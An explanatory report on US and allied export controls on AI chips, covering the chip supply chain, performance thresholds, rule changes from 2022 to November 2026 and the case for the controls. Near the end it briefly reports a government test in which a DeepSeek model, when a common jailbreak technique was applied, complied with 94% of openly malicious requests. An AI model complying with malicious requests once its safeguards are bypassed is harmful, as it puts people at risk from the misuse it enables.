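# US and G7 Semiconductor Export Controls as Global AI Governance: Effectiveness and Fairness

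## What chip export controls are and how they work

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send an item abroad, or to send it to certain buyers or for certain uses. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to the machines that make those chips, chiefly to keep both out of China. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading makers of chipmaking machines, later adopted related controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. It has revised them repeatedly, most recently on 19 November 2026.

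People disagree about whether the controls achieve their security aims and whether they are fair to the many countries that had no part in writing them. Both disputes depend on who makes which part of a chip and how American law can bind a factory in Taiwan.

### Why AI needs its own chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the outputs are useful. Nearly all the work of training and running one is multiplying grids of numbers. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A model needs an enormous number of these steps, but most do not have to wait for one another, so a chip can perform many at once. An ordinary processor has relatively few, powerful cores that work through varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed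 for drawing images, has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different data.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, then added circuits just for multiplying and adding grids of numbers. Its first "tensor cores", in 2017, used 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle to multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that the speed of Nvidia's data center chips on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 1.4 years, while the rate at which memory supplies them with data took more than three years to double. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so AI chips now carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor.

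The three technical inputs to AI are chips, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments choose to control compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program, but a supplier can withhold a chip because it is a physical object. A chip's capacity is easy to measure, and the large clusters that advanced AI needs are hard to hide because they draw so much power. A few companies also dominate several steps of chip production, so a government with authority over one of them can affect global supply.

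### One chip from design to data center

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, shows how countries divide the work of making chips. Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no factory to make it. Its engineers depend on specialised design software, and MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, lists programs from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys among the industry's chokepoints. The United States could therefore block exports of the finished design and deny a foreign rival the software for creating another.

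The factory needs machines that print, etch and test the chip. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML of the Netherlands first, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. According to MacroPolo, one system costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The Netherlands could stop sales of these machines by itself. Japan and the United States could each withhold other tools that an advanced factory would struggle to replace.

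Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then prints Nvidia's design onto silicon discs. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026), describes TSMC as the maker of almost all AI chips. If Taiwan refused to supply them, every major chip designer would be affected at once, including American ones.

Three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. If South Korea refused to supply a buyer, Micron would be the only major supplier left. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites an industry analyst's estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. *SK Hynix invests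 in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML by the end of 2027. A Dutch refusal to supply that equipment would therefore eventually affect Korean memory production as well.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory, and TSMC also carries out this step for the leading chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90%, by value, of the world's supply of both HBM and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025. Scarcity can therefore limit access much as export controls do, since a new designer would have trouble buying HBM or packaging even with every licence it needed.

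Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, or Dell and Supermicro of the United States, install the chips in servers and ship them to data centers. Companies in many countries can assemble, resell or host servers, so no single government could block access to these services worldwide. This makes this stage the natural place for diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country that no licence covers.

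The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea thus hold most of the power to refuse supply. Of these, only the United States and Japan belong to the G7, a group of large, rich democracies that also includes Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. A decision by the G7 alone would therefore leave out Taiwan, which makes the chips; the Netherlands, which makes the only EUV machines; and South Korea, which makes most of the memory.

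### The control list and how it measures a chip

The Commerce Control List is the oldest of the American tools. It lists goods, software and technology, each under a code. Advanced chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. An exporter looks up the item, then the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the most important group for chip controls is D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

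BIS could not simply list products by name, since a designer could sell the same chip under a new one. It set numerical limits instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the highest theoretical number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 follows an industry habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed on a chip's datasheet usually includes it already. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. A chip can typically handle twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits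 both give a TPP of 4,800. Where a chip's formats give different results, the highest counts.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero, but the rule counts only ordinary, dense calculations.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count. Without a density limit, a designer could sell several small, efficient chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, for the buyer to link together. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a density of 19.4, which implies a die of about 815 square millimetres. A die of that size with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would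 have a density of about 5.9, and BIS set its upper density limit at 5.92. Smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 therefore face nearly the same standard per square millimetre.

Nvidia's H20, made mainly for export after the 2023 rule, shows how a chip can be designed around such limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the TPP of the B300, Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, is 3.54 times that of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, which puts the H20's TPP at about 2,375 (15,832 × 3.54 ÷ 23.6). If the H20's die is as large as that of the H100, which is also in the Hopper family, its density is about 2.9. The table compares both chips with each limit in the 2023 rule.

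| Limit in the 2023 rule | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP about 2,375, density about 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1: TPP of 4,800 or more | Caught | Clear |
| 3A090.a.2: TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Caught | Clear, on density |
| 3A090.b.1: TPP of 2,400 or more but under 4,800, and density of 1.6 or more but under 5.92 | Above the range | Clear by about 25 points of TPP |
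| 3A090.b.2: TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 or more but under 5.92 | Above the range | Clear by about 0.3 on density |

The large die helps Nvidia because, at a TPP of 2,375, any logic die bigger than about 742 square millimetres keeps the density under 3.2, and silicon that does little computing still counts toward the area. The 2023 limits also didn't cover memory, so Nvidia could slow the H20's arithmetic and still give it plenty of fast memory. In December 2024, BIS added separate limits on HBM sold by itself. They start at a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack, though CSIS notes that older types with up to 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre could still go to Chinese buyers who would not use them for AI.

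Analysts use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), to add up different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. An H20 counts as roughly 0.15 H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit is rough because it relies on paper specifications, which can differ from real performance.

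### Buyers, uses and licences

Controls based on a product's specifications do not distinguish between buyers, such as a hospital and a weapons laboratory, so BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of named companies and institutions. Sellers generally need a licence to send a listed company goods that they could sell freely to an unlisted one. The December 2024 update added 140 names from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Listed companies can evade the controls by buying through other firms. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the Chinese technology group, and the chipmaker SMIC had used networks of shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment.

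End-use controls restrict sales based on what the buyer will do with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced one for supercomputers in China, and the same package restricted sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Many chipmaking machines work equally well for old and new generations of chips, so the same machine may be legal to sell to one factory and illegal to sell to another. Most of these controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under US regulations includes awareness that the use is highly probable. CSIS points out that the bureau has only a few hundred employees to monitor trillions of dollars of exports, so enforcement depends heavily on how carefully companies check their customers.

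The newest end-use control covers remote access, which means using chips over a network while they stay in a data center in another country. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one site or across linked sites. That equals about 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each.

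All of these tools lead to an application for a licence, and the policy for reviewing applications can matter more than the requirement to apply. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise, which in practice is close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200, and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets several conditions, including that an independent American laboratory must test each shipment and that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies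 are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States. An H200 shipped to China directly from Taiwan still faces the presumption of denial, so an American agency has a say over the chip even when it is exported from another country.

### Why a Taiwanese factory obeys an American rule

US export law has long covered foreign products with enough American content, which in most cases means more than 25% of the product's value. That test would miss much of what TSMC makes, because a chip made from Taiwanese silicon to a Chinese company's design may contain almost nothing American. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, such as chipmaking tools.

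The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* describes several versions of the rule, including one for advanced computing. Suppose a Chinese company orders a chip as powerful as the H100 from TSMC. The advanced computing rule applies if the chip meets three conditions. First, its performance must reach the thresholds on the control list, as this chip's does. Second, it must be a direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, even if it was built outside the United States. One such machine on the production line is enough. Third, the chip's destination must be covered. In late 2024 the rule covered three groups of countries, with some allies excepted, and companies anywhere with Chinese parents;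 its scope is now worldwide. If the chip meets all three conditions, it is subject to American export rules even though it was made abroad, and TSMC needs a licence to send it to China.

The first Trump administration used this reasoning in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. The Biden administration applied it to Korean memory chips in December 2024, on the grounds that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment in all their chip production. The same update extended it to chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American equipment, which CSIS said could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine on Earth. BIS exempted machines shipped from countries that apply equivalent controls. In practice, this exempted Dutch and Japanese companies shipping from their home countries, but not South Korean ones.

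The United States can enforce its export rules on foreign companies because they depend on American suppliers and customers. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which need spare parts and servicing, and its largest customers for AI chips are American. BIS can fine a company that breaks the rules or forbid American firms to deal with it. Losing its American suppliers would cost TSMC far more than any Chinese order could bring in. Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML are in much the same position.

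Companies inside China have less to lose by violating the controls. CSIS reports that the US government does not expect to enforce the December 2024 rule against Chinese firms operating at home. The rule targets the foreign companies that might otherwise supply them. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, remarked that Huawei had openly mass-produced goods in defiance of the controls.

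## What the controls are meant to achieve and how the rules have changed

Four aims recur in the official US texts on the chip controls: to deny advanced AI to China's military and security services, to slow China's frontier AI (its most capable models) in general, to slow its chip industry, and to keep an American lead. A rule that serves one aim can work against another. The controls could also succeed at one and fail at the rest, so they need to be judged against each aim separately.

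### The stated aims and what would count as success

When BIS announced the original rule on 7 October 2022, it said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. BIS gave much the same reasons four years later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule of 19 November, lists dangers that include more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The controls achieve this first aim if China's armed forces, police or intelligence agencies lack some AI capability they would have had without the controls, or get it later or on a smaller scale. This is hard to achieve because a military laboratory may need only a few hundred chips. If Chinese buyers wanted a million chips and the controls stopped 99% of them, the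 remaining 10,000 would be plenty for such a laboratory.

Most of the Chinese companies that want these chips are commercial, but BIS restricts them because the computing power that trains and runs advanced models can also support military and intelligence work. BIS also states a broader aim in the November rule, writing that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so it targets frontier AI rather than every use a Chinese technology company has for chips. The controls would succeed if they made Chinese developers reach a given level of ability later or limited them to running their models for fewer users. A gap between the best American and Chinese models does not prove this by itself, since some gap might exist anyway, so analysts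 have to estimate how much of it the controls caused.

The third aim is clearest in the rule of December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to its abstract, BIS wrote parts of it "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain destinations. The controls achieve this aim if Chinese factories make fewer advanced chips, or worse ones, than they would with free access to foreign machines. But the controls also work against it, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to buy from Huawei, and those orders help pay for the industry that the equipment rules are supposed to hold back. A fair assessment has to include both effects, and its result could differ between 2026 and 2035.

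Keeping an American lead is the vaguest of the four aims. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, similarly welcomed the November 2026 rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race".

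But officials have also justified chip sales to China as a way to maintain the US lead. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales to China easier in January, cites the need to maintain "technological superiority". Its conditions are intended to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much less ambitious goal than Sullivan's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had gone further in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

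The lead can therefore be measured as the distance between the best American and the best Chinese AI, or as the share of the world's AI that runs on American chips. Selling H200s to China might raise that share while shrinking the distance. The distance could also grow simply because American companies build data centers faster, in which case the controls would explain little of the growth.

### Closing gaps, 2022 to January 2025

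For the first two years, BIS mostly tightened the rules. It would set a limit, companies would find a lawful way around it, and BIS would move the limit.

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept most of its chips' arithmetic speed, cut their data exchange to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and it stopped Americans from supporting those factories without a licence, wherever the equipment came from.

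In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange limit and judged chips by total processing performance and performance density instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China. From 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needed a licence for these chips, even if it was operating in another country such as Singapore. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more chipmaking machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a third rule, which added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Foreign factories then needed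 a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered.

Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory separately and use it to finish AI chips of their own design. The December 2024 rule closed that gap and added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions and quotas that varied by country. It also introduced a control on the unpublished weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of the most capable models. The rule changed the purpose of the controls as much as their scope, since earlier rules had tried to keep chips from China and this one would have influenced where the rest of the world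 built its AI.

The other rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with chip factories. A few months earlier, TechInsights had found TSMC-made silicon in one of Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei had not been able to order lawfully from TSMC since 2020. The rule requires factories to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled data center chip, unless a trusted designer, a trusted packaging company or a low transistor count shows otherwise.

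### Bargaining and revenue, 2025 to early 2026

The second Trump administration also began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia the H20 needed a licence for China, which stopped sales and led the company to take a charge of $4.5 billion. In May BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant the licences after all. Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had been holding back. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China.

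None of the four aims explains the 15% share of revenue. Paying the government doesn't make a chip less dangerous to national security, and a chip that poses no such danger should not need a licence on those grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these rules, refers to other countries' military potential and American leadership in technology, but not to revenue. It also forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence application.

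Trade talks led to another retreat that autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. The rule addressed the shell companies and subsidiaries that listed firms had used to keep buying. Six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. In return, China was to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The exchange is defensible, since the United States needs those minerals for weapons as well as cars, but it shows that officials did not treat this control as indispensable.

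The H200 decision combined security and revenue aims. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review with a ceiling on total processing performance (TPP) more than four times the bureau's main limit. The H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the administration had blocked nine months before the January rule. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States for testing, and a 25% tariff on such chips let the government collect its share on arrival.

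Under the January rule, a Chinese company could apply for H200s for a site in Shanghai and get case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial for the same chip. There would be little reason to treat Singapore more strictly if the only concern were what Chinese companies can do with the chips. BIS did ask applicants for a list of any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and for a plan to screen out unauthorised users.

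### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had made it unclear whether sales to that Singapore subsidiary still needed a licence. The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad dated from 2023, but for the strongest chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded it into a new worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS said that it would not enforce the new requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the old one still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the rollback created this ambiguity.

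BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a licence was still required for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself was. This rule was already two and a half years old. BIS also said that legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice.

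The controls did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips instead of buying them. BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center operator in Malaysia could therefore lawfully own thousands of H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to buy them.

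### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule closes much of that gap. Its licence requirement applies once a data center gives customers headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 758 H100s), directly or through a third party. BIS will review applications case by case, so these rentals come under US supervision but are not banned.

Newer chips use up the allowance much faster than H100s do. A B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so roughly 214 B300s reach the threshold, compared with about 5,050 H20s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model of December 2024 on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s would need about five months for the same job. The threshold therefore allows serious research and the training of older-generation models, but very little training at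 the frontier of late 2026.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Sites count together if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four unlinked sites with 700 H100s each would apparently stay under the limit. They would be of little use for one large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but they could still run finished models for customers. The firm suggests that operators consider separating capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

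Several provisions are meant to close other ways around the rule. If a data center starts with Japanese customers and later takes on a Chinese one above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply, so a covered chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server. This particular control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

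Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". These would affect the chips they buy next rather than the ones they already have, so they should matter most to operators who plan to expand. Morrison Foerster also call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", understandably given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

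A second part of the rule requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. Chips for a Malaysian company therefore need a new licence even when a Microsoft data center in Malaysia could receive the same chips without one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS mentions import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system as possible responses to governments that tolerate evasion.

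The third part tightens the January 2025 presumption for chip factories. Factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip is harmless if its designer comes from a place that needs a licence for advanced chips. Finally, the rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

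BIS used its power under the 2018 Act to put the rule into effect without first asking for public comments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, and BIS may still revise it. Shipments already on their way got a conditional 30-day grace period.

The rule's authorship is also unusual, because BIS's announcement (2026) attributes it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury's role suggests a possible link to trade negotiations, because its secretary, Scott Bessent, led the 2025 talks with China. According to the Korean-language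 *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (Park, 2026), Reuters noted that the rule came out shortly before Trump was to meet Xi Jinping. The rule could be a bargaining position, like the Affiliates Rule a year earlier, or a sign that the administration no longer wanted to hold back for the sake of the talks. BIS gives only security reasons, and how it handles the first licence applications will be better evidence of the rule's purpose than the timing.

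## The case for the controls

The Biden and Trump administrations have disagreed about particular chips but given similar reasons for controlling them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, favoured a "small yard, high fence", which The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes as strong protection for a few critical technologies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI.

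Congress has mostly pushed for stricter enforcement. In April 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. A year later the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations.

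The most detailed arguments for the controls come from outside government. Two Washington research institutes, the Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), have published them, and so has Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic stands to gain from the controls because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips. But the Institute for Progress, which sells no AI models, reaches much the same conclusions.

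### The argument step by step

Their argument has four premises:

1. Compute is a main input to capable AI, and it is where the United States has its clearest advantage.
2. Advanced chips are physical and countable, and very few companies make them, so governments can restrict them.
3. Withholding chips therefore slows a rival more than any rule on software could.
4. AI is advancing so fast that even a partial delay is worth having.

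The evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, the regular improvement developers see when they train models with more of it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A more efficient training method might halve the cost of reaching each level, but Amodei argues that developers respond to such savings by training better models for the same money.

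By his numbers, greater efficiency alone may also not be enough for a developer short of chips to catch up. If a developer with $10 million of compute and a rival with $100 million both double their efficiency, each gains about 6 percentage points and the gap stays at 20. If only the smaller developer does, the gap falls to 14. To close it, that developer would need a tenfold improvement that its rival could not copy. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods soon, since they too were always looking for savings.

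China is strong in most of the other inputs. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that China trains more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, can generate several times as much electricity, and has the same access to public internet data. Compute also helps developers find better methods. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which argues that more chips lead to better products, more revenue and then more research.

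Controlling chips is practical partly because few companies make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item of equipment or material restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Belfield adds that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips, so the controls can exempt the chips in phones and cars. Advanced AI chips also become outdated within a few years, which limits the value of a stockpile.

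Small quantities of chips are easier to smuggle than large ones. Amodei argues that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. This is a good argument for using the controls to slow China's frontier AI as a whole, but a much weaker one for using them to deny AI to China's military, which may need only a few hundred chips.

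Software is much harder to withhold than chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. If distillation works well, it weakens the case for chip controls, since a developer without enough chips can benefit from results that American chips produced. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes a good deal of compute, and it wants the government to act against both distillation and Chinese access to chips.

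The value of a delay depends on how quickly AI improves. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month with its help than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model a year ahead of its rivals could use that year to repair its own systems or break into theirs. Amodei also raises the possibility that a temporary lead could become permanent if AI systems help to build better ones. If progress slowed, a year's delay would matter less, and China would have more time to build up its own chip industry.

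### Why supporters don't expect a complete halt

Supporters therefore judge the controls by how much they cost China and how large a gap they preserve. Sanders, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says the controls work despite smuggling because they "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". Chinese developers bear this cost and American ones do not. A Chinese company might, for example, pay a smuggler's markup or assign engineers to make weaker chips work.

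AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by the historian Chris Miller, considers what Chinese chip factories would have achieved without the controls. The chipmaker SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would probably then have made more advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. By this comparison, the controls succeeded in holding back Chinese chipmaking, but Miller found that they had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

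The Institute for Progress projected that in 2026 American companies would get 31 times as much new compute as Chinese ones under a perfectly enforced ban, about 11 times as much with some smuggling, and less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its best chip. In these projections, smuggling reduces the American advantage by almost two-thirds, though legal sales of the B30A would reduce it by more.

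This is why supporters can admit serious failures and still want to keep the policy. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It recommends a 64% increase in BIS's budget, software that checks a chip's location, and rewards for whistleblowers. In 2025, the Institute for Progress blamed poor administration for the failures and said the rationale "remains sound". It quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

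This standard is risky because supporters can fit almost any result to it. They can treat a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work and Chinese progress as a reason to tighten them. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The criticism is strongest if supporters claim only that the controls impose some burden, since nearly any restriction does. A claim that the controls will produce a gap of a stated size by a stated date is easier to test.

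Supporters disagree on how strict the controls need to be. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress would also ban all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories use in place of EUV. Bessent was content with the rules as they stood in November 2026. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that he told CNBC "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

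### A lead as time for caution

Some supporters also want a lead because they think it would make AI safer. When two developers are almost level, either one could fall behind by stopping to test a model, so both have a reason to release early. Governments may hesitate to regulate for the same reason. A developer that is a year ahead could spend several months on testing and still release first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety proposals would set American developers back by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. Losing 2% of their compute would reduce that advantage to 9.8 times.

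Anthropic adds that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices. It cites a count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and a US government test of a DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test covered only that one technique. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards.

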